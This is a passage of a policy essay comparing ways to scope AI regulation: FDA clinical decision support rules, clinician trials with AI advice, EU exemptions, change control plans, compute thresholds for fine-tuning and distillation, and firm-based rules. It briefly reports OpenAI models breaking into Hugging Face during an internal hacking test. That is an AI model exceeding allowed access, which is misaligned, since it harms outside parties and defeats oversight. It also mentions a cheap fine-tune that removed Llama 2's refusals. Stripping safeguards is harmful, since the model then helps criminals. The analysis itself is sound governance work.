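The best argument for scoping by use is that it places the regulatory burden on the uses that cause harm. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants can do serious damage with a tiny fraction of a frontier model's compute, so a compute threshold set for frontier models would miss it. A large model may be harmless when it writes a birthday poem but dangerous when it chooses a drug dose. In Schuett's comparison of definitions, only those based on application avoided covering harmless cases.

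Regulators can also test a product against its stated use. They can compare a blood pressure estimate with a cuff reading, but there is no equivalent test for a general-purpose product. A stated use also does not become outdated the way a numerical threshold does, because developers need less compute every year to reach a given ability, whereas diagnosing a stroke is the same task as in 1987.

Those advantages depend on the seller having a reason to declare the use. A company selling a diagnostic tool to hospitals has to tell them that it diagnoses, and a firm that plays down its claims loses some customers. WHOOP wanted to call its insights "medical-grade" because the phrase attracts buyers. Developers of general-purpose AI have much less need to make medical claims, since users discover the medical uses for themselves.

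The test is weaker still for the harms that most concern frontier AI legislators. An attacker may use a model to write malicious code, but the developer did not intend that use and will not advertise it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's intended use for them was an internal test of hacking ability. Even an accurate account of that use would not have alerted a regulator to the danger.

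## The exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check

In 2016 Congress also took some software that advises doctors out of the device definition, provided that the doctor can check the advice. Regulators call such software clinical decision support, and it gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. Under the 21st Century Cures Act it is not a device if it meets four conditions:

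1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
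4. Its maker intends it to let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug for a patient with weak kidneys. If it also shows the kidney test result and the passage in the drug's label that calls for the reduction, the doctor can check both and might have reached the same conclusion alone. If it shows only the dose, the doctor has to trust the recommendation or ignore it.

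The review condition reflects a view about who answers for mistakes. The FDA oversees products, while state boards license and discipline doctors. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group that lobbied Congress for the exemption, argued that if users can reach their own conclusions, any error they make is a matter for the state boards (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). But the condition depends on whether the maker intends the software to let doctors check its reasoning, so a maker can meet it even if no doctor ever does.

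### Four readings of the same words

The statute's wording has stayed the same, but the FDA has interpreted it four times. It published two drafts, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017) and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019). It issued final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), in September 2022 and replaced it in January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

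| Question | 2017 draft | 2019 draft | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, signals and patterns | Anything that needs a laboratory test system or a sensor system fails | Much the same | Repeated measurements also count as a pattern | Same, but vital signs from separate appointments generally do not count |
| One recommendation or several | One is acceptable | One is acceptable if it only "informs" care | Options only; a single answer or a risk score fails | A single answer still fails, but the FDA will not enforce if only one option is appropriate |
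| Time-critical decisions | No general rule | Software that prompts immediate action fails | Fails the conditions on recommendations and on review | Fails the condition on review |
| Automation bias | Not part of the test | Not part of the test | A reason to reject single answers and urgent uses | A reason to reject urgent uses |
| What the doctor can check | Enough to reach the same answer alone, from public sources | Inputs, data and logic, which need not be public | Also validation results and gaps in the patient's data | Much the same, but a general summary of the method can be enough |

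The line between a test result and a pattern is hard to draw. One laboratory glucose result is medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software that examines five consecutive intervals between heartbeats is a device even if it only suggests further tests, but software that uses the average number of steps a lung patient walks each day can be exempt. The FDA concedes that single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum, and it gives examples instead of a cut-off.

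The biggest changes concern recommendations. In its 2019 draft guidance, the FDA borrowed from the international risk grid and exempted software that informed a doctor's decision but not software that drove it. As FDA Law Blog's *The Incredible Shrinking Exemption* (2022) explained, the final guidance replaced that distinction with a stricter requirement that the software offer more than one option. A program that matched a confirmed cancer diagnosis to one approved drug was therefore a device. In 2026 the FDA listed a very similar program as exempt, one that tells a doctor that a patient belongs to the group for which a cancer drug is approved.

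The FDA's 2022 guidance relied on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. A doctor may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because no advice appeared. The FDA argued that this bias is worse when software gives a single answer or time is short. The 2026 guidance no longer applies the argument to single answers. It also moved urgency out of the condition on recommendations, though the first version, issued on 6 January, contained stray references to it that the agency corrected on 29 January. This change has less effect than it appears to, because software must meet all four conditions and urgent uses still fail the one on review.

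The review condition was strictest in the 2017 draft, in which the FDA wanted doctors to be able to reach the same recommendation on their own from published sources. A program that chose blood pressure drugs with an undisclosed algorithm was therefore a device. In 2019 the agency accepted unpublished sources if the developer explained them. It also proposed not to regulate software for minor conditions such as seasonal allergies, even if its reasoning was unexplained, but the 2022 guidance omitted this allowance.

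### The objections to the 2022 reading

In February 2023, the coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance. Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed another petition that July (McCarty, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*, 2023). The critics also included the current chairman of the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

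The critics' main argument was that the statute exempts software that supports or provides recommendations, which includes software that gives only one. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* pointed out that software giving a risk score, an urgent recommendation or a single option would not qualify under the guidance, though nothing in that part of the statute excludes it. The argument is strong against the rule on single answers but weaker against the rule on urgent decisions, because Congress also required that the doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and a doctor with thirty seconds to act can't.

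Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wrote in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that many makers of electronic health records had left out analytical features to avoid regulation. AI tools are most useful inside the record, where they can combine notes, test results and reports, but Gottlieb feared that adding one could turn the whole record system into a device. The 2022 guidance doesn't fully support the fear about combining sources, since it lists as exempt several programs that combine a diagnosis, test results and a patient's age and sex. The 2017 draft, issued under Gottlieb, would have been stricter on language models than the 2022 guidance, because a doctor would have needed public sources for everything behind a model's advice.

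Some companies welcomed the 2022 guidance for its clarity. MedTech Dive gave the examples of Bayesian Health, which makes software that detects sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms that find heart conditions in electrical recordings. Both were working on products that the FDA would have regulated anyway.

In 2026 the FDA made changes that gave the critics much of what they wanted. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called it unusual to make such changes without first asking for public comment.

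### Three products under the 2026 guidance

A drug-interaction alert is the easiest case. A doctor orders a blood thinner for a patient who already takes a drug that strengthens it, and the record system shows a warning. The software compares the patient's medicines with published labels, so it needs no image or signal, and the doctor can read the label to check the warning. The FDA lists such alerts as exempt and recommends a direct link to a current source.

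Small differences in what software does can change whether it is exempt. Software that warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, is exempt. Software that judges from a patient's symptoms and digoxin level whether the drug is poisoning them, then recommends the antidote, is a device because the decision is urgent.

A sepsis risk score is also a device. The FDA uses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as an example when it describes software that detects a dangerous condition and alerts staff. Such software gives a specific diagnosis and leaves staff little time to check it. If it analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings, it also fails the exemption's condition on signals. Calling the output a "risk" helps only for slower diseases. The FDA will not enforce the rules against software that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight,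 smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will if the software predicts them for the next 24 hours.

A language model that drafts a treatment plan with citations is hard to classify. In 2022 any treatment plan for a specific patient failed the condition on recommendations. In a similar example in the 2026 guidance, software drafts a plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, and a professional should review, revise and finalise it. The FDA will not enforce the rules against this software if only one option is clinically appropriate. The maker has to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and has to do so in advance if its model writes a new plan for every patient.

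Such a model also has to meet the other conditions. It becomes a device if its maker has it read scans in addition to the radiologist's report. Its sources must be ones that medicine accepts, which is difficult to show for a model trained on much of the internet. It must also let the doctor review the basis of the plan, which could mean either the evidence for the plan or the process that produced it. Citations may be enough to review the evidence, because a doctor can open the guideline and see whether it supports the dose. They show very little about the process, because the model may have settled on a drug and then found a paper to go with it. The 2017 draft was about evidence, while the 2022 guidance asked for a summary of the "logic or methods". The 2026 version mentions that summary only as something a developer could include.

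A plan for a patient with stable diabetes, with citations the doctor can check, probably falls outside FDA oversight, but a plan for a patient with septic shock does not. The same model can write both, and a 2025 experiment by Weissman and colleagues found that instructions did not reliably keep models from giving emergency advice. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* suggests that even fairly specific recommendations for acutely ill patients may now fall outside the device rules. That is true when doctors have time to think, but the exemption still does not cover urgent decisions. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (Morgan, 2026) warns that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting.

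### Whether review protects patients

The exemption assumes that a doctor who can check advice will catch bad advice. The best-known test of a widely used tool concerns a sepsis model that Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released in 2018. The model scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. The researchers measured the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model got 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis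 cases, or 67 per cent of the total.

A doctor who examines every flagged patient can dismiss the false alarms, but must see about eight patients for each real case. Doctors cannot review an alert that never appears, so the review condition doesn't help with missed cases unless staff keep looking for sepsis on their own. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a later study, reports that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

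Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version is a different type of model, which Epic trains on each hospital's own records using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and it was better at every site.

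With the alert threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would still see four to eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what the scores meant. As Epic recommends, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases, and if they count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent there. Among the cases it caught, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, which could be valuable. As of August 2025, however, more than 100 health organisations were still using the first version.

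These studies measure the software alone. Trials of doctors who receive AI advice test the exemption's assumption more directly, and their results are mixed. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure, some with an AI diagnosis. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a good model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points when the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the explanations only reduced the loss to 9.1 points. The exemption does not cover products that analyse X-rays, and a highlighted X-ray is a poorer explanation than a cited guideline. Still, the clinicians could review a basis for the advice and mostly failed to notice that this basis was wrong.

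Language models seem to cause the same problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained to use AI, a chatbot's advice on six cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That half scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored about 85 per cent.

Doctors can also err by ignoring good advice. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who could not scored 74 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Gottlieb attributes part of this to the chatbot being outside the patient's record, so that doctors had to consult it separately.

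The most encouraging result came from working clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs the clinics, reported on 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI tool that checked their notes made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the study's design is useful because it reverses the arrangement in the Cures Act, in which software makes a recommendation and a clinician checks it. The clinicians in the study recorded their own judgement first, and the tool interrupted only when it found a possible mistake.

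Clinicians may also get worse at checking software as they use it more. UCSF CODEX worries that a generation that learns medicine with such tools will lose skills. A 2025 Polish study found that experienced doctors detected precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop.

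### Designing for the exemption

A maker that wants to avoid FDA review has reason to design its software to meet the four conditions. Under the 2022 guidance, that meant showing a list of options even when one was clearly best. *FDA loosens AI oversight* (Lazarus, 2026) describes complaints that the FDA's interpretations had made tools less helpful and more confusing. A ranked list may not encourage much thought, because a hurried doctor can accept the top item as easily as a single answer.

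Showing sources has a similar weakness. A developer can put its explanation of the data, the method and the validation in a panel that opens when the doctor clicks on it. In its guidance, the FDA advises putting the most important information first and keeping the rest available, which is sensible because few doctors would read everything at once. But doctors then see the full explanation only if they open the panel, and the FDA does not ask anyone to measure how often they do. It says only that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. Software can therefore meet the condition even if its users approve its output without checking the explanation.

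Supporters of the exemption can answer that the rule was meant to produce this behaviour. Before 2016 a developer had little legal reason to reveal the inputs or the evidence behind a recommendation, but now it can avoid an expensive review by doing so. Even if most doctors ignore the sources, a sceptical colleague, a pharmacist or, after something goes wrong, a lawyer can check them. A list with reasons also lets a doctor consider facts that the software does not have, such as a patient's refusal to take a certain drug. The coalition's argument about responsibility doesn't depend on every doctor checking every time, just as doctors aren't expected to check a medical textbook's sources each time they use it.

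That answer is fairly good for tools that apply published guidelines, because the sources are the reasons for the advice. It is weaker for statistical models, for which a doctor needs to know how well the model works on similar patients. Hospitals are better placed than individual doctors to check that, and a federal rule for health record software, completed in 2023, helped them by requiring developers to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its training data, outside validation and update schedule. In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to drop the requirement. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion piece by the founder of the company Precoh, objects that these disclosures covered software outside the FDA's reach and that each hospital would now have to investigate every product alone. The proposal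 was not yet final in August. If it takes effect, developers of exempt tools will no longer have this binding duty to disclose, and mostly the FDA's recommendations about explanation will remain.

### The European exemption for minor tasks

The exemption for minor tasks in the EU's AI Act, Article 6(3), also depends on the human's part in a decision, but it works differently. A system on the high-risk list escapes the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. It must do at least one of the following:

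- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished, such as polishing the wording of a letter
- detect departures from earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating the documents that an official will read.

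The 2024 text also requires the developer to document its assessment and register the system, whereas in the United States the maker of exempt decision support software does not have to tell the FDA that the product exists.

The American exemption covers software at the centre of a decision and relies on the human to check it. The FDA describes exempt software as meant to "enhance, inform and/or influence" the doctor's decision. The European one covers software at the edge of a decision, and influence is the very thing that can disqualify it. A warning about a finished prescription comes close to the second European category. A drafted treatment plan would fit none of the categories comfortably, though the American guidance may leave it alone. (Medical software that is high-risk because it needs outside approval cannot use Article 6(3).)

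The European test handles automation bias better, because it doesn't assume that a tired reviewer will disagree with the machine. Its weak point is the word "preparatory". A program that summarises a hundred asylum files is doing preparatory work, but an official who reads only the summaries won't see what the program left out. The developer is the first to judge whether the summaries materially influenced the outcome, which is a question of fact.

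### A "human decides" exemption for AI agents

Lawmakers could adapt either exemption to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking many actions in a row. An exemption for agents whose actions a human approves would sound reasonable and encourage developers to keep people involved. Its effect would depend on how many actions a person can think about before approving them.

During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models took a hacking action roughly every 25 seconds for five days. If a supervisor had needed one minute to understand each of the 17,600 actions, the review would have taken 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. A developer could ask for approval of the overall plan instead, but a plan to "complete the security test" would not have mentioned Hugging Face, because the models came up with that step later.

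If an exemption for AI agents used the Cures Act's wording, it would depend on whether the developer intended a human to be able to review the agent's work. An approval button and a log would be strong evidence of that, even if users approved every action. The FDA's exclusion of time-critical decisions would transfer better. Under a similar rule, an agent would lose the exemption whenever it acted faster than its supervisor could follow. Lawmakers could also consider what the agent is technically able to do. If an agent cannot send money, delete data or reach an outside system without a person's approval, its supervisor has far fewer decisions to review, and an inspector can test whether those restrictions work.

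The European wording would exempt few agents, since an agent that completes a task does more than prepare for it. It might exempt an agent that only gathers documents, but gathering information can itself be harmful if the agent breaks into a system to get it, as in the July break-in.

Neither version would do much about deliberate misuse. A clinician who reviews the advice usually wants the patient to recover, but a criminal who uses an agent to attack a hospital's network may read every step carefully and approve them all.

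## Products that keep changing, and rules aimed at the developer

Anyone who writes a rule for a product has to decide when a changed product becomes a new one. An inspector can examine a sepsis score or a language model, but its maker may replace the software a month later, and the findings would then no longer describe the product on sale. If every change made a new product, officials would have to review even spelling corrections, but if no change did, a firm could win approval for a modest program and gradually turn it into a different one.

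### When changed medical software needs a fresh review

The FDA has the longest experience with this problem. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually file a submission called a 510(k), in which they argue that a product is equivalent to an existing one. FDA regulations require a maker to file another 510(k) before selling a version with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or with a major change in its intended use.

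Firms and officials sometimes read "major" and "significantly" differently. The FDA explained the words in 1997 and tried again in 2011, but manufacturers said the new version would vastly increase the number of submissions. Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it in 2012, according to the law firm Sidley (2017). For software, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) now leads the maker through four questions:

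1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, the maker normally needs no new submission.
2. Does it only restore the software to the specifications that the FDA cleared? Again, the maker normally needs no new submission.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not already control, or call for a new safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker normally has to submit.
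4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the maker normally has to submit.

A maker who rewrites an algorithm to save more patients probably has to make a new submission, because the regulation covers any significant effect, good or bad. Passing the maker's own tests doesn't remove this requirement, since the regulation concerns what a change could do.

The FDA also guards against small changes that add up. For each update, the maker must compare the new version with the one the agency last cleared, not with the previous release. Suppose a firm updates a heart-rhythm program ten times, and each update raises the share of dangerous rhythms it misses by half a percentage point. No single update matters much, but the tenth version misses five percentage points more than the cleared one, and the firm should have gone back to the FDA at some point along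 the way. The firm itself decides whether an update requires this and keeps its reasoning on file for inspectors.

### Changes approved in advance

This system suits software that changes occasionally. Developers retrain machine-learning devices on new data to change their performance, so nearly every worthwhile update could need a new submission. In 2019 the FDA suggested that a maker could describe its future changes in the original application and have them approved along with the device. Congress put this approach, called a "predetermined change control plan", into law in December 2022.

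FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol specifies the data, the retraining method, the passing scores and how the maker will tell users. A maker that follows an authorised plan can release the changes without another submission.

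In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, an intensive care program monitors a patient's heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the cleared version catches 90 per cent of episodes and sounds 100 false alarms a week. The plan allows a new version if false alarms fall significantly and the share of episodes caught falls by no more than two percentage points, allowing for statistical error.

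- A version with 60 false alarms that catches 90 per cent can go on sale, with updated labelling.
- A version with 40 false alarms that catches 85 per cent is outside the plan, even if nurses would prefer it.
- A version that also turns out to predict instability before it begins needs a new submission if the maker wants to claim that ability, although nothing else about it has got worse.

The test method matters as well as the result. In another of the agency's examples, a maker of ventilator software carries out a change described in the plan but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it must submit again.

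Makers have used such plans for software that is used on real patients. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The paper reports that the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used in training.

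The law also keeps the baseline for comparison fixed. When a competitor claims that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan, the FDA compares the product with the device as it was before the planned changes.

Most makers have not taken up the option. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan (reported in Eglovitch 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, 15 of them in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026. Of these, 22 were cleared in 2025, so at most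 12 were cleared in 2024, fewer than the 15 in the previous count.

The FDA's records may be part of the problem, since the radiology study found that the agency's database and its summaries did not match for 9 of the 34 devices. In every count, only a minority of makers use plans, though the radiology figures suggest that use is growing.

Even the number of AI devices depends on what counts as a new device. The FDA's list had 1,614 entries in October 2026, but *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* points out that successive versions of one product appear as separate entries if the FDA authorised them separately. In radiology, 1,080 entries represented 870 devices.

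*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the change control plan the standout innovation in the FDA's system because it sets the limits of acceptable change in advance. This is fair for a device with a narrow task and a score that everybody accepts. But the public summaries of the radiology devices did not include retraining triggers or continuous monitoring plans, so hospitals could not tell when an update was due.

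The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", unless the developer defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

Plans fit generative AI less well, because its developers cannot list the abilities that retraining will add. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that makers could rerun benchmarks on a modified device. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the agency did not specify what evidence a maker needs when another AI model chose the change.

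### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission treats the original developer's later work on a general-purpose AI model as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another firm that modifies the model becomes a "provider", with a developer's legal duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test in the Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2025) is whether the firm used more than a third as much compute for the modification as went into the original model.

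For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's line for systemic risk, the limit for modifiers is 10^25 operations, or about $14 million of rented computing. If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the limit falls to a third of the systemic-risk line, or 3.3 × 10^24.

| Compute used for the modification | Modifier knows the original figure | Modifier cannot find it out |
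|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | Provider | Provider |

The second row has an odd result. A modifier can acquire legal duties because the original developer did not disclose its compute, which large developers often keep secret.

A firm that exceeds the limit on this model must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. Its technical documentation only has to cover the modification.

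The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. If all the parameters are retrained, the rule in effect covers modifiers that used at least a third as much data as the original developer, which few firms do. The Commission expected the rule to cover few modifiers at first, and its *General FAQ* describes those it does cover as exceptional.

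The abandoned Diffusion Rule set its limit on added compute for models built from published weights at a quarter of the total. This is the same as a limit of one third of the original model's compute, because the original accounts for the other three quarters.

Neither version tracks danger closely. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, and it then refused almost no harmful requests. The retraining used well under a thousandth of the original compute. A similarly small modification could change the systemic risk of a much stronger model. The Commission's reasoning partly addresses this, since it implies that the original developer should foresee small modifications and allow for them in its risk assessment. Making every hobbyist a provider would achieve little, because someone who removes safeguards to help criminals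 is unlikely to comply with a provider's obligations.

The one-third rule also lacks the FDA's protection against changes made in instalments. Read literally, it compares each firm's modification with the original model. Three firms could in turn each add 9 × 10^24 operations to the model in the example, nearly doubling its training compute, without any of them becoming a provider.

### California's "substantially modified" models

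California's SB 53 adds the computation used in later training to that of the original run, but it does not make clear whether the developer must have done the original run itself. If the developer need not have done it, a small firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's published model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, counts as having trained a frontier model.

The law requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it does not define that phrase. A company that updates its model every month must decide for itself which updates are substantial and which earlier version to compare them with. SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, was more exact. Under it, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

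### Distillation

All these rules measure how much a developer added to a particular model. A developer can also obtain a strong model's abilities without changing its parameters. In distillation, the developer trains another model (the student) to imitate the answers of the strong one (the teacher).

In a 2025 experiment, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed how little compute this can take. They trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on 1,000 questions, with answers and reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On the 30 problems of a mathematics contest for American school pupils, the model solved 8 before the training and 15 after it, or 17 when the researchers made it think for longer.

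Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to pretrain the model, by the six-operations rule. The extra training took at most 2.5 × 10^19, or one part in 140,000 of that. This is good evidence that a compute test for modifications can miss a large change in performance. Qwen probably had much of the ability already and the examples drew it out, so the result is weak evidence that 1,000 answers can teach a model a wholly new skill.

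In the EU, the developer of a distilled model must count the original model's compute as well as the compute spent on synthetic data, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If a developer distils the model of 3 × 10^25 operations into a student that takes 2 × 10^24, the EU total is at least 3.2 × 10^25, which puts the student above the systemic-risk threshold. California would count the 2 × 10^24, and perhaps the operations used to generate the original model's answers, so the student would fall far below the state's 10^26 threshold.

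The EU's method better reflects what the student can do, but it is harder to apply. Muennighoff's team could not have done the calculation, because Google has not published Gemini's training compute. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that developers cannot feasibly trace the compute behind synthetic data, since they rarely use a whole generated dataset. When a developer generates its own data, counting all of it, used or not, would largely avoid that difficulty but overstate the total. It would not help when the developer collects text from the web that other people's models generated.

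The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That threshold would have exempted students and hobbyists, but also Muennighoff's method at almost any scale.

Distillation can also mean that the model a company studies is not the one it sells. A company might train a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and release a student trained with 5 × 10^25. Under SB 53, it would not have to produce a release report for the teacher, because it never released it, or for the student, because it is below the compute threshold. But training the teacher still makes the company a frontier developer. If it is large enough, it must publish a safety framework that covers its own use of the teacher.

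### Certifying the firm

A company usually changes more slowly than its products. When the FDA published its guidance on software changes in 2017, the news site Healthcare Dive quoted a critic who expected only marginal gains until the agency shifted its focus from individual products to the software vendor. The FDA was already trying this through its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, announced that July. In September it chose nine participants from more than 100 applicants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

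The FDA planned to appraise each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A company that passed could sell its lowest-risk software without review and its riskier software after a shorter review. In return, it would give the agency data on how its products performed in use. In October 2018 three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, asked the FDA what legal authority it had for this.

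The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach would need a change in the law. Congress had tied the agency's powers to devices, so officials could not excuse a well-run company from the submissions the statute requires, or make participants provide more information than the law already required. They therefore tested the idea on volunteers, largely through an existing route for new types of device. Once the FDA authorises a device by that route, any other company can cite it as a precedent, even if the FDA has not appraised that company's culture.

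The pilot included too few products to show whether companies that score well on such an appraisal make safer software. Three months after it ended, Congress authorized the FDA to use change control plans, under which the agency still regulates individual products rather than developers.

Firms change as well. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in 2021, while the pilot was running, and Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. An agency that certifies companies has to decide whether a company is still the one it certified after a takeover or layoffs.

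### Size as the test

Pre-Cert gave companies a reason to pass the FDA's quality test, because passing reduced their duties, whereas AI legislation that adds duties for larger firms gives companies a reason to stay below the size threshold. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", a company that meets both the law's compute threshold and, counting its affiliates, its $500 million revenue threshold.

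New York's 2025 bill instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Legislators later replaced that figure with California's revenue test. Illinois followed the same general pattern in 2026. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would also start from 10^26 operations and sort developers into tiers by size. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the very largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to check their safety work continually.

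The three state laws rely on published frameworks, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A framework suits a changing product because the company writes it once and then applies it to future models.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan took the idea further in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They argued that legislators should stop using a compute threshold as the main trigger and instead regulate companies whose yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds a high figure, such as $1 billion. Their main reason was that much of the danger comes from what a company does before and around a release, such as using a model internally or failing to protect its parameters and research secrets.

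The Hugging Face break-in a year later supports that argument, since one of the two models involved was unreleased. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and many colleagues (2026), including Ball and Ramakrishnan, also want auditors to examine a company's practices as a whole. They warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Officials therefore need a way to notice important changes even under company-wide rules, and the co-authors propose new reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

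### Hard cases for firm-based rules

The cases below compare SB 53's heavier duties with a trigger of $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

| Developer | SB 53's heavier duties | Spending trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with billions from investors and no sales | No | Yes, once it spends enough |
| Small laboratory that distils a strong model cheaply | No | No |
| Subsidiary of a large group, with a model above 10^26 | Yes, because the group's revenue counts | Depends on whether the group's spending counts |
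| Government research institute | Probably not | Yes, if it spends enough and officials can see its accounts |
| Bank with a small fraud-detection model | No | No |
| Carmaker spending $2 billion on self-driving software | No | Yes, unless the definition excludes it |

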